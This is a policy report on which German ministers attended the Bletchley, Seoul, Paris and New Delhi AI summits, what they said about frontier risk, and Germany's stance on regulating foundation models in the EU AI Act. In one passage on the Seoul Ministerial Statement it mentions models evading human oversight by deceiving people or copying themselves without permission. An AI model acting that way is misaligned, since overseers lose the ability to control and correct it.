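# German federal ministers at the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and India AI summits

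## The four summits and who represented Germany

Governments held four international summits on artificial intelligence between November 2023 and February 2026, at Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The series began as a British initiative on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Later hosts widened its scope to include work, innovation and sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries. Each summit ended in at least one joint text, none of them legally binding. Germany sent representatives to all four, first under Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, and from May 2025 under the Christian Democrat Friedrich Merz.

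The British hosts focused the first summit on "frontier AI". The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the term mainly for highly capable general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It also includes narrower systems with comparably dangerous capabilities. The models that meet this definition change as technology advances, so those of 2023 differ from those of 2026. The participating governments worried about deliberate misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about systems that escape their makers' control because they do not act as people intend.

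While Germany took part in these talks, it was also negotiating binding law in Brussels. The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024 and applicable in stages, has two main parts relevant here. The older part sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few outright, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, if providers manage risks, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure duties, and most other uses face hardly any obligations. The newer part covers general-purpose models, however they are later used. Their providers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these most capable models must also test for dangers, reduce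 them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. In November 2023 the EU's institutions were still arguing over the newer part, and Germany was heavily involved.

| Summit | Date | Who represented Germany | Texts | Did Germany join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Digital minister Volker Wissing (day one); Vice-Chancellor Robert Habeck and the official Benjamin Brake (day two) | Bletchley Declaration | Yes |
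| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders' session, online: speaker not named in the official accounts. Ministers' session: state secretary Stefan Schnorr | Seoul Declaration, with the Seoul Statement of Intent as annex; Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes, all three |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | Chancellor Olaf Scholz | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | Yes |
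| New Delhi | February 2026 | Digital minister Karsten Wildberger; state secretary Bärbel Kofler | AI Impact Summit Declaration | The EU did; Germany in its own name probably, but unconfirmed |

### Who was in charge of AI in Berlin

No single German ministry was in charge of AI policy in 2023. Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, officials from three ministries reported to the German parliament's digital committee. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), a transcript of that sitting, gives the clearest account of how the ministries divided the work. Benjamin Brake, head of digital and data policy at the digital ministry, told members that the economics and justice ministries led on the AI Act. His own ministry, which then also handled transport, led on the G7.

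The G7 track, called the "Hiroshima process" after Japan's presidency that year, had just produced eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. In the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen urged companies to sign the code.

A summit on frontier AI did not fit neatly into either of these two policy areas, and the ministries shared it. Daniela Brönstrup of the economics ministry served as sherpa, the official who prepares a summit for the politicians, and Brake was her deputy. The ministers also came from different parties. Habeck, the economics minister, was a Green, and Wissing, the digital minister, belonged to the market-liberal Free Democrats. At Bletchley, Wissing talked about the AI Act, a law on which other ministries led. Brake assured the committee that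 the government spoke with one voice on AI regulation.

### Bletchley Park

The fullest account of the German delegations at Bletchley is in the federal government's *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park*, a written answer from January 2024 to questions from the AfD, a far-right opposition party. Wissing led a delegation of four on 1 November, and Habeck led a delegation of twelve on 2 November. The government chose the two ministers based on their responsibilities and availability. It left out the labour and research ministries, saying that neither research nor AI's effects on work were central to the conference. Neither delegation included anyone from outside government.

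On the first day, digital ministers from 28 countries met people from companies, universities and civil society. On the second, heads of government or their deputies met in a small group, while the digital ministers met again in parallel. Habeck took Scholz's place in the leaders' session, as Anna Christmann, the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, told the committee.

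Accounts differ slightly on who sat in the ministers' track that day. Daniela Kluckert, parliamentary state secretary at the digital ministry, told the Bundestag committee that Wissing and Brake had represented the ministry on both days. Later in the same sitting, Brake said he had stood in for Wissing on the second. Brake's account is more reliable because he was there and was describing his own role.

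Wissing met with industry on the first day. He discussed the Hiroshima process, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) with Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta. On the sidelines of the conference, he also discussed international AI governance with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. The German government reported that neither conversation led to any joint measures. Habeck held no formal talks with foreign companies at the summit, but stayed until 3 November to see Britain's energy and trade ministers, Claire Coutinho and Kemi Badenoch. The government itemised roughly 48,500 euros in travel costs, of which about 34,700 went on his delegation's outbound flight in a government aircraft.

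Officials did some of the more lasting work. Brönstrup had a bilateral conversation with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist whom the British had chosen to chair a new international panel of experts on AI risk. Germany nominated Antonio Krüger of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence to that panel. Brake valued the first day mainly because so many digital ministers were there, which allowed several bilateral talks about the new G7 code of conduct, though none with China.

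#### Did Wissing sign the declaration?

Kluckert told the committee that the participating states had agreed on the text of the Bletchley Declaration in advance. The EU had collected its member states' positions and negotiated with the other countries on their behalf. Germany held no direct negotiations over the text with China, Saudi Arabia or Brazil, the three countries a Green member had asked about.

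EU documents support Kluckert's account. On 25 October, a week before the summit, a "final version of the communiqué" was already attached to the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (2023). Two days later the Council of the European Union (2023), where the member states' governments sit, asked them to vote yes or no by 5 p.m. on 30 October. All delegations voted yes, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2023). Germany had therefore approved both the negotiations and the EU's endorsement of the result before Wissing arrived in England.

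That vote covered the EU's endorsement, but Germany also appears in the declaration under its own name, next to the EU and five other member states. The published text ends with a list of "countries represented" and has no signatures or ministers' names. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that the countries attending "agreed to" the declaration on 1 November. Wissing was the German minister present that day, and Habeck flew in the next day. So "Wissing signed the declaration" is defensible as shorthand for "Germany joined it while Wissing was representing the country", but the official documents don't support the claim that he physically signed it.

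Germany joined a modest agreement. The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop policies in light of them, while recognising that national approaches might differ. They said developers of frontier models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but did not require them to test. The German government had aimed only to compare approaches and agree on some first common ones, and by that measure it called the summit a success. It had no plans to host a summit itself, and South Korea and France had already offered to host the next two.

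### Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit of May 2024, which was smaller and partly virtual. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired the leaders' online meeting on 21 May, which lasted an hour and 42 minutes. The ministers met in Seoul the next day.

It is unclear who represented Germany among the leaders at Seoul. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded Germany's attendance without naming anyone, and the official participants list, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names only governments and organisations. The best hint is in the Italian government's *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which lists Germany among the countries whose "leaders" took part and separately mentions that the United States and the European Commission sent vice-presidents. Read strictly, that would mean Scholz took part. But one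 word in a press release is weak evidence, especially since Habeck had filled the German leader's seat at Bletchley.

Germany sent Stefan Schnorr, state secretary at the digital ministry and a senior official below Wissing, to the ministers' session. A press photograph in BTA's *South Korea AI Summit* (2024) shows him next to the two hosts, the British technology secretary Michelle Donelan and the South Korean science minister Lee Jong-ho. Schnorr also met Japan's parliamentary vice-minister Nishida Shoji to discuss the Hiroshima process and the results of the summit, according to *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

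Germany endorsed three texts in two days at the Seoul summit, all reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, which lists innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as related goals. Its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, covers cooperation in AI safety science and became relevant to the German debate about a safety institute.

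The third text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, came from 27 countries and the EU and is the most specific of the three on risk. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave real help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China attended the ministers' session but did not join the statement. A state secretary, rather than a minister, represented Germany.

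The EU again prepared its part in advance, this time in a hurry. The Commission showed drafts of all three texts to the member states on 8 May 2024, took written comments and delivered revised versions on 13 May. According to the Council of the European Union's *Bericht an den Rat und Ersuchen* (2024), two stages of approval had to be merged because the organisers announced late that they wanted the texts signed at the summit. The member states' ministers were due to give their formal consent on 21 May, the day of the leaders' session.

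### Paris and New Delhi

Scholz's coalition broke apart in November 2024, when the Free Democrats left it. Wissing left the party but stayed on as minister. Scholz was therefore leading a minority government when he went to the Paris summit in February 2025, less than two weeks before the federal election of 23 February. It was the first of the summits that a German chancellor attended in person. It is not clear which ministers or state secretaries came with him.

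Paris was a much larger event, with about 1,000 participants from 87 countries, according to Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue*. President Emmanuel Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired it. The agenda was also broader. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Frontier risk, the reason for the first summit, was no longer a separate topic.

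Member states commented on drafts of the final statement at three meetings in January 2025, and the Commission submitted the finished version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened. About 60 countries, including Germany, adopted it, but the United States and Britain, which had started the series, refused.

After taking office in May 2025, Merz separated digital policy from transport and created the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation under Karsten Wildberger, a former retail executive. The new ministry also took over the lead on the AI Act, so Wildberger was now responsible for both areas that Wissing and Habeck had divided between them.

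Wildberger represented Germany in New Delhi in February 2026. Bärbel Kofler, parliamentary state secretary at the development ministry, went with him, as did a business delegation, whereas the 2023 teams had come entirely from government. Kofler's portfolio was more relevant in New Delhi than it would have been at Bletchley, because the hosts had made the spread of AI's benefits their main theme. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) summarises for Indian readers the seven headings of the final declaration, which include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, social empowerment, and secure and trusted systems.

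Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the governments made no concrete commitments in that declaration and only referred to voluntary initiatives. It lists the signatories as 86 countries and two international organisations, which probably explains the "88 countries" in Bhavsar's headline.

The text of the India declaration also existed before the delegations met. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) went out to member states on 13 February, and the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen was to endorse it for the EU, according to the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026). That endorsement does not show that Germany joined separately, since the EU and Germany were listed separately in Bletchley and Seoul. Germany's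 absence would be surprising, however, because 86 countries joined, including the United States and China.

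## What the ministers said about frontier AI risk

Both German ministers at Bletchley pushed for the summit to pay more attention to AI's benefits. Neither denied the risks, but they wanted governments to talk about AI first of all as something useful.

### Opportunities first at Bletchley

Volker Wissing, the digital minister, told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle in its report *AI* (2023), "We want the best technology, not the best regulators." He argued that Europe needed trustworthy AI of its own to stay competitive. The same report quotes Yoshua Bengio, who wanted companies to prove that a model was safe before they built it, and who thought that even the models due in 2024 might be very dangerous. Wissing's quoted remarks are about who will make the technology, and don't address Bengio's argument or how dangerous AI might become.

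Benjamin Brake, an official in Wissing's digital ministry, told the Bundestag's digital committee on 15 November 2023 that the ministry had worked hard before the summit to get AI's opportunities onto the agenda. The ministers' track on the second day included a session on them, which the German side used to make the case for AI in health. Brake was answering Maximilian Mordhorst, a Free Democrat like Wissing, who had complained of a "minimal consensus" centred on risks. According to the Bundestag transcript, Brake largely agreed, saying that the summit had concentrated on risks, including some that might lie much further in the future.

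It is hard to tell how much Germany influenced that session. The UK government had published five objectives for the summit in early September, and its summary lists the fifth as showing how safe development would let people use AI "for good globally". Some discussion of benefits was therefore likely even without German influence.

Robert Habeck, the economics minister and vice-chancellor, made much the same argument among the leaders. On his arrival he told reporters that AI was mainly a major opportunity, and gave examples from climate protection, early warning systems, and the detection and treatment of disease. According to *Germany's Habeck*, the North Macedonian outlet Meta.mk's version of a report by the German news agency dpa, he also acknowledged that people could misuse the technology. He said the EU wanted to regulate its use for that reason, but did not aim to restrict the technology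 itself.

Anna Christmann of the economics ministry told the committee that Habeck had also asked for the leaders' summary to mention opportunities right at the start. She said the whole government had a clear line of always pointing to the opportunities and discussing the risks together with other countries. If she meant the chair's statement on safety testing, Habeck got most of what he wanted. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) discusses testing new models for dangers in its first paragraph and AI's "great potential for the economy and society" in its second. The hosts had already made a similar concession in the Bletchley Declaration, which opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities".

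Habeck was more specific about open source. Anyone can download, run and alter an openly released model, which makes outside scrutiny easier. According to Daniela Brönstrup, the senior economics ministry official who accompanied him, Habeck raised the subject himself and called open source a double-edged sword, because openness could also give attackers a way in. The scientists in the room disagreed sharply about open source.

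In the Bundestag, the committee's Green chair, Tabea Rößner, referred to the opposite fear that new rules, including an executive order the US president had just issued, would favour companies that keep their models closed. Christmann replied that the summit had reached no conclusion on open source. Brönstrup expected the new international panel of scientists to take it up.

### Distant risks and present harms

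More than 100 civil-society organisations also objected to the summit's focus, for a different reason. In an open letter to Rishi Sunak on 30 October 2023, they complained that the communities and workers most affected by AI had hardly any part in the summit. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) announced the letter, which the group had coordinated with the British trade-union federation TUC and the Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a closed-door event that spent too much time on speculation about remote "existential risks". They added that the companies building the AI systems were now trying to shape the rules. UNI Global Union, an international union federation, quotes Kate Bell of the TUC, who was concerned that AI was already helping to decide how people work, who gets hired and who gets fired.

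Brake and the letter's signatories agreed that the summit focused heavily on far-off dangers. Brake wanted some of that attention to go to AI's benefits, while the signatories wanted it to go to people AI was already harming.

Parsa Marvi, a Social Democrat, raised the objection in the digital committee, this time about the Bletchley Declaration itself, which had not been published when the groups wrote their letter. He asked whether the declaration dealt mainly with risks in the distant future and far too little with present ones. Christmann said the government had also noticed the focus on frontier AI. She defended it on the grounds that the most capable models would bring further changes, but added that governments must also watch the effects of current models very closely and that this had to be part of the international talks.

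Her reply conceded the main point but named no present harm and proposed no action. The British summary gives her some support, since participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. The German government had a weaker case on who took part. It had not brought the labour ministry, although the unions were complaining about the neglect of workers. Daniela Kluckert of the digital ministry assured Marvi that the government involved civil society closely in digital policy, for instance through an advisory board, but it had taken only government representatives to Bletchley.

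### Did Germany ask for mandatory safety tests?

Members of the AfD stated in the preamble to their written questions about Bletchley that the government had "apparently" failed to win support for mandatory safety tests. They cited an article in the German daily *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. If the article is right, Germany wanted much tougher rules at Bletchley than its ministers' public remarks suggest.

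At the leaders' session, Germany, nine other countries, the EU and ten companies backed a voluntary statement on safety testing. The governments recognised their "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release and under each country's own laws. They planned to invest in public testing capacity, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results where they could do so safely. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* describes the deal as legally non-binding. The British summary uses the firmer phrase "state-led testing" for checks on the next generation of models before release, but the statement does not legally require any company to submit a model.

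The AfD members asked which positions Germany had taken and whether these differed from the declaration. In its reply, the federal government neither confirmed nor denied that it had demanded mandatory tests. It said that it emphasised AI's opportunities when talking to partners and supported international rules and standards to minimise or exclude risks. Its praise for the summit proves little, because a government that had lost an argument over testing could have written the same.

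Some participants at Bletchley wanted binding rules. The British summary records that "multiple participants" expected governments to give the existing voluntary commitments a legal basis in due course. Someone also suggested that in certain circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. The summary doesn't identify who raised these ideas, so it is unclear whether Germany raised either one.

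The AfD's claim is best treated as unconfirmed. The preamble wrongly lists eight technology companies as signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, which only governments joined. The companies joined the separate statement on testing. Someone who confused the two documents may also have misstated what the newspaper reported about Germany. A call for mandatory tests of frontier models would also be hard to reconcile with what Wissing told Deutsche Welle, with Habeck's remark about not restricting the technology, and with the lighter duties for model developers that Germany was seeking in Brussels that month. Settling the question would take a statement from a minister or an official who was in the room.

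### What Germany accepted in Seoul

In Seoul, six months later, governments went into more detail about severe risks. Germany joined both main texts, but only the ministers' text contains thresholds. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders support a "risk-based approach" and recognise the particular responsibility of companies that develop and deploy frontier AI. They only "note" a set of companies' safety commitments, and name no specific danger. The declaration's annex on safety science is also general, and includes plans to share information about models and create common tests.

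The ministers went further the next day in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They addressed two dangers, models that help with chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight, and outlined how governments might decide when a model had become too risky. Governments would first define the capabilities that could cause severe harm, then identify the level at which a model's risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". For example, a model that could help someone make a nerve agent might cross the threshold without safeguards but stay below it if reliable safeguards blocked that help.

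The ministers also said an assessment could take into account a model's capabilities, its "propensities" (what it tends to do), how well its safeguards withstand attack, its foreseeable misuse, and how widely people use it. They wanted more data on models with advanced "agentic" capabilities (the ability to carry out tasks with some independence).

These statements committed Germany to fairly little. The ministers said they "recognize" their role in creating frameworks for managing risk and promoting credible outside evaluations. The thresholds were still only a plan, and the ministers did not say what a government should do when a model crosses one.

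The statement is also weak evidence of what German ministers thought, because a government may accept a joint text that differs from what it argued for. The Seoul agenda did suit the German government better than the Bletchley one, since the hosts had put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. Wissing and Habeck had asked for something similar in 2023, but that doesn't mean they caused the change.

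### Scholz in Paris

The proposals on thresholds were due before the Paris summit of February 2025, but the declaration Germany signed there does not mention them. Fifty-eight states signed it, including China but not the United States or Britain, as did the EU and the African Union Commission (AI Action Summit, 2025).

The signatories' priorities included wider access to AI, avoiding market concentration, better working conditions and environmental sustainability. They announced a platform for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. These were much closer to the demands in the 2023 open letter. Safety takes up one short paragraph, in which the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there and promise to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity". They do not mention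 weapons or the loss of human control, which the ministers had singled out in Seoul.

"We need more investment in AI," Chancellor Olaf Scholz said before joining the conference, according to a dpa report that European Newsroom published in machine translation. He said Germany was among the world's leaders in research, and many of the people behind well-known AI models had studied, researched or taught at German universities. Europe also had enough capital for investments of hundreds of billions of euros, as in the United States, he said, but it still needed to get the private capital market to finance the growth of AI companies in Germany and Europe.

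In that report, he comes closest to discussing risk when he briefly mentions the "challenges" of AI while praising European research. Unlike Habeck in 2023, he does not mention misuse there.

At the Paris summit, more than 60 European companies, including Siemens, Volkswagen and Deutsche Bank, joined an "EU AI Champions Initiative", and more than 20 large investors earmarked 150 billion euros for AI projects in Europe over five years. The German news service Table.Media remarked in *Mandate for the new government* (2025) that Berlin had played no part in the AI investments announced in Paris and that AI had barely featured in the election campaign. German companies had joined the initiative, so the criticism applies only to the government. Scholz had said that Europe must now use these opportunities, but according to Table.Media his own government had contributed none of the money.

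Bärbel Kofler of the development ministry (BMZ) spoke about risk more directly at a side event in Paris. She asked whether AI would deepen divides or become "a force for good", and wanted it to be a project for all of humanity, "not just for a privileged few". BMZ's account of the event, *AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), added deepfakes, false news and high energy consumption to the dangers. Like Christmann in 2023, the ministry was concerned with harms that people could already observe.

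### Wildberger in New Delhi

Karsten Wildberger, digital minister under Friedrich Merz, went to New Delhi a year later worried instead about dependence. He wanted Germany to have alternatives to the few American and Chinese companies that supply most of the leading AI. "Sovereignty plays a crucial role," he said in The Tribune's *India-Germany AI Pact will accelerate future collaboration, says German Minister*, referring to digital sovereignty, the ability to use and develop technology without depending on a few foreign suppliers. He did not expect Germany to achieve this alone, and proposed that it work with India and other countries to develop leading technology.

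He also praised the summit for discussing safety. In the dpa report *Greater AI cooperation with India* (2026), he named security, open standards and technology sharing as common concerns of Germany and India. He gave no examples in these reports of what could go wrong with an advanced model.

Wildberger and India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, launched the India–Germany AI Pact on 18 February 2026. Wildberger had concluded an alliance with Canada days earlier, and heise online's *AI Pact with India* describes the two agreements as parts of one strategy against the dominance of American and Chinese platforms. India would contribute software talent and a fast-growing digital economy, and Germany would contribute its industrial companies. Wildberger also hoped to help German firms grow and diversify their supply chains.

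The pact covers industrial AI, trustworthy AI, skilled workers, joint research and AI for social purposes. The governments will first name contact points, draw up a work programme and look for pilot projects. They also want to make it easier for Indian students and skilled workers to move to Germany, and will "explore" joint research on computing capacity and industry-specific models. The joint text contains no budget or targets, so the pact alone will do little to reduce Germany's dependence on foreign AI.

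The German and English versions differ on regulation. *Deutschland und Indien schließen Pakt für KI (2026)*, a press release from the digital ministry (BMDS), summarises the point on trustworthy AI as including an exchange on how to implement the EU AI Act and India's national AI programme. In the English joint text, the ministers promise cooperation on transparency and risk management "while avoiding unnecessary and restrictive regulatory frameworks" that could hold back innovation and growth. The German summary omits this passage, though the ministry published the English text on the same page.

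The warning is vague, because the ministers named no law and hardly any government would defend regulation it considered unnecessary. Still, Wildberger was the minister responsible for the AI Act in Germany, and the warning comes directly after a promise to exchange experience with that law.

The summary also differs from the joint text in listing coordination in international forums, such as the AI summits, as the pact's sixth field of action. The sixth heading in the English text is about implementation, and the text never mentions such coordination.

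### From Scholz to Merz

Germany continued to put AI's opportunities before its risks after the change of government. In a 2026 joint statement on AI security, Germany and Britain named the "enormous opportunities" of advanced AI before "new risks to our security", according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*. Habeck had asked at Bletchley for opportunities to be put first. Even the German AI Safety and Security Institute, which the Merz government set up in 2026, is to assess the opportunities of advanced models as well as their risks, according to the research institute LawAI.

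The ministers' reasons for concern changed more. Wissing was already worried about competitiveness in 2023, but Wildberger treated reliance on foreign AI as a danger in its own right. In July 2026, after a breach involving an OpenAI test, he called for Europe to become self-sufficient in AI faster and said it was "five minutes to midnight". According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach*, he also wanted more "appetite for risk", meaning more willingness among European companies to invest in data centres. By then his government had also decided to test frontier models itself, which Scholz's ministers had not planned to do after Bletchley.

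## Whether the EU AI Act should regulate models or uses

At Bletchley, digital minister Volker Wissing warned against a "contest for the strictest regulation", which he thought would cause massive economic disadvantages. Members of the AfD later quoted the remark from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in written questions, and the federal government did not dispute it. The summit produced no binding rules, so the warning was more relevant to the AI Act, which the EU was then finishing.

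The usual reasoning behind such a warning is that developers have to pay for tests, documentation and legal advice. If Europe demands more of these than other places do, a young European company has to pay for them from the start, while an American or Chinese rival can grow at home under looser rules and comply later, when it has much more revenue. Investors and engineers may then go where building is easier. Daniela Kluckert of the digital ministry told the Bundestag's digital committee on 15 November 2023 that Germany wanted regulation but also wanted to prevent a regulatory race, and that governments therefore had to coordinate internationally.

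According to the Bundestag transcript, Reinhard Brandl of the conservative CDU/CSU, then in opposition, told the committee that 73 per cent of large models were American and 15 per cent Chinese. He thought it made more sense to ask how Europe could get more models than how to regulate the few it had.

One weakness in the argument is that the AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model or system in the EU, so OpenAI has the same duties there as a German start-up. Small companies, however, have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of complying.

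### What Germany wanted in November 2023

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by intended use and did not mention foundation models, which the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. The Council of member states added general-purpose systems in late 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed duties for the developers of the underlying models.

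In October 2023 Spain, which chaired the Council, proposed a compromise with transparency duties for all foundation models and additional duties for "very capable" ones, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement that the German developer Aleph Alpha co-signed. On 9 November Germany, France and Italy came out against the plans to regulate foundation models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called this a sudden U-turn and reported that the Parliament's representatives ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

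Six days later, Anna Christmann of the economics ministry told the committee that the German government wanted to distinguish between developing a model and applying it. For development, it sought transparency and some basic general information. The core of the Act would deal with applications.

This position follows from treating the Act as product regulation, which the government said it had always done. It said rules should start where risks arise. Under product regulation, a manufacturer has to show that a finished machine is safe for its purpose, and the authorities do not normally regulate every technology inside it. For AI, that would mean checking a recruitment tool much more strictly than a recipe generator, even if both run on the same model.

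### The joint paper with France and Italy

In mid-November, Italy, France and Germany presented their alternative in a "non-paper", an informal negotiating document. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) argues that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology. It opposes "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposes "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

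Developers would have to provide a model card for every foundation model, briefly describing what the model can do and where its limits are. The card might give the model's size, its intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A governance body could help write guidelines and check how developers used the cards. Companies could report developers who broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations.

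Developers would face no penalties at first. The EU could introduce penalties after an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the problem. It would first have to study the failures and the likely effects of sanctions.

It is unclear how "mandatory" the commitments were. The paper expressly requires only the model cards, and a developer who failed to produce one would initially have faced no penalty. Reuters, in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), described the commitments as voluntary but binding on the companies that signed up.

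The governments also opposed a two-tier system with stricter rules for some foundation models. According to Reuters, one reason was that a code binding only the large, mostly American providers might seem to help smaller European ones but could lead customers to trust the smaller companies less. This argument is surprising from opponents of binding duties, because if customers prefer suppliers that have to follow rules, binding law could also help European developers.

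Wissing was very pleased with the agreement and told Reuters that Europe had to "regulate the applications and not the technology" to be among the world's leaders in AI. Franziska Brantner, a Green state secretary at the economics ministry, was more cautious. She said the proposal balanced opportunities and risks in an area of technology and law that was still unexplored.

### The case against the German position

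Yoshua Bengio, who was about to chair the international panel on AI risk, became one of the most prominent critics. He and thirteen other AI specialists argued in Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe's *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), an article in the French newspaper *Le Monde*, that it would be neither fair nor desirable to place almost the whole regulatory burden on companies that build applications. Developers train models on huge amounts of data, and other companies build those models into products. Even the developers do not understand exactly how their models work. A car or medical equipment manufacturer that used an unreliable model would be responsible for its faults, while the model's supplier would not.

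The specialists therefore supported the Parliament's version. Under it, developers would have to manage risks and give their customers full, intelligible documentation, and independent experts would test the models before release and regularly afterwards. The specialists feared a wave of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents, and thought a voluntary code too uncertain to prevent it. They answered the economic argument by saying that complying with European law would work as a label of trust and give Europe's new model developers an advantage at home and abroad.

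In *Not regulating AI should be out of the question* (2023), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties gave the hypothetical example of a healthcare provider that uses a general-purpose model for a chatbot, which then gives patients false and harmful information. The provider might have to fix the chatbot but would lack access to the data and information needed to do so. Shrishak also criticised the French company Mistral for releasing a model without safeguards. Within days, users had shown that it would give detailed instructions for ethnic cleansing.

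Other critics concentrated on enforcement. Verfassungsblog (2023) dismissed the joint paper as lofty principles without external checks or sanctions. That is a little too harsh, because the paper allowed for a supervisory body and later penalties, though neither was certain. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, noted that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties. He wrote that Parliament wanted to put exactly these requirements into the Act (quoted in Meyer, 2023, *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*).

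#### Was Berlin protecting Aleph Alpha?

On 15 November, Joana Cotar, a member of the Bundestag without a party group, asked the government whether there was any truth to an accusation by Bengio. She said he had accused Germany, France and other states of trying to torpedo the talks on general-purpose AI to support national champions such as Aleph Alpha.

Christmann replied that the government was working to move the negotiations forward and wanted reliable rules as soon as possible. It wanted the best conditions for those developing AI models in Europe, and that was "the position of the federal government and no other". Cotar then asked whether the Germans had discussed the matter with Bengio at Bletchley. Daniela Brönstrup, who had met him there, confirmed that they had talked but did not say whether the AI Act had come up.

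Christmann's answer did not refute the charge, because Aleph Alpha developed AI models in Europe and would have benefited from the policy she described. The company had also signed a statement on the Spanish plan in October. Meyer called the government an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha, which had received funding from SAP and Bosch.

But none of this proves that the government acted on Aleph Alpha's behalf. The digital industry association Bitkom, which represents many companies, also supported the joint paper, and Wissing had a general economic reason to oppose strict rules. Aleph Alpha's lobbying probably added support for a position that the ministers already found attractive.

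### Who can control the danger?

The two sides disagreed about where harm from AI starts and who is best placed to prevent it. Bitkom argued that a model's size does not show how risky it is, and that a model's developer cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of applications that others build. Shrishak and Bengio's group replied that application builders cannot fix a model they did not train and cannot inspect.

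Each argument fits some dangers better than others. Whether a recruitment tool treats women fairly depends heavily on how an employer uses it, and the model's developer may never learn of that use. But a model that can help someone make a chemical weapon has that ability whatever product it is built into, and its developer is in the best position to find it before release. If the developer lets anyone download the model, later rules for applications cannot get the copies back. Habeck had raised a similar worry about open source at Bletchley.

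The three governments had partly accepted this. They wanted model cards to include security tests and codes of conduct to protect foundation models "against abuse", which only makes sense if developers can control some of the danger. Six months later, in Seoul, Germany joined a ministerial statement that described severe risks in terms of what a model can do. The claim that risk lies only in applications was therefore hard to defend. Germany's stronger argument was that nobody yet knew which tests and standards would work, so a law might lock in the wrong ones.

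### The December compromise and Germany's approval

EU negotiators reached a provisional deal in early December 2023. It kept the risk-based rules for uses, which Germany supported, but added two tiers of binding duties for model developers.

| Question | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act as agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for all models | Model cards under codes of conduct | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, required by law |
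| Stricter tier | Rejected | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| Penalties | None at first, possible later | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
| Supervision | A governance body that "could" check model cards | The Commission, through its AI Office |
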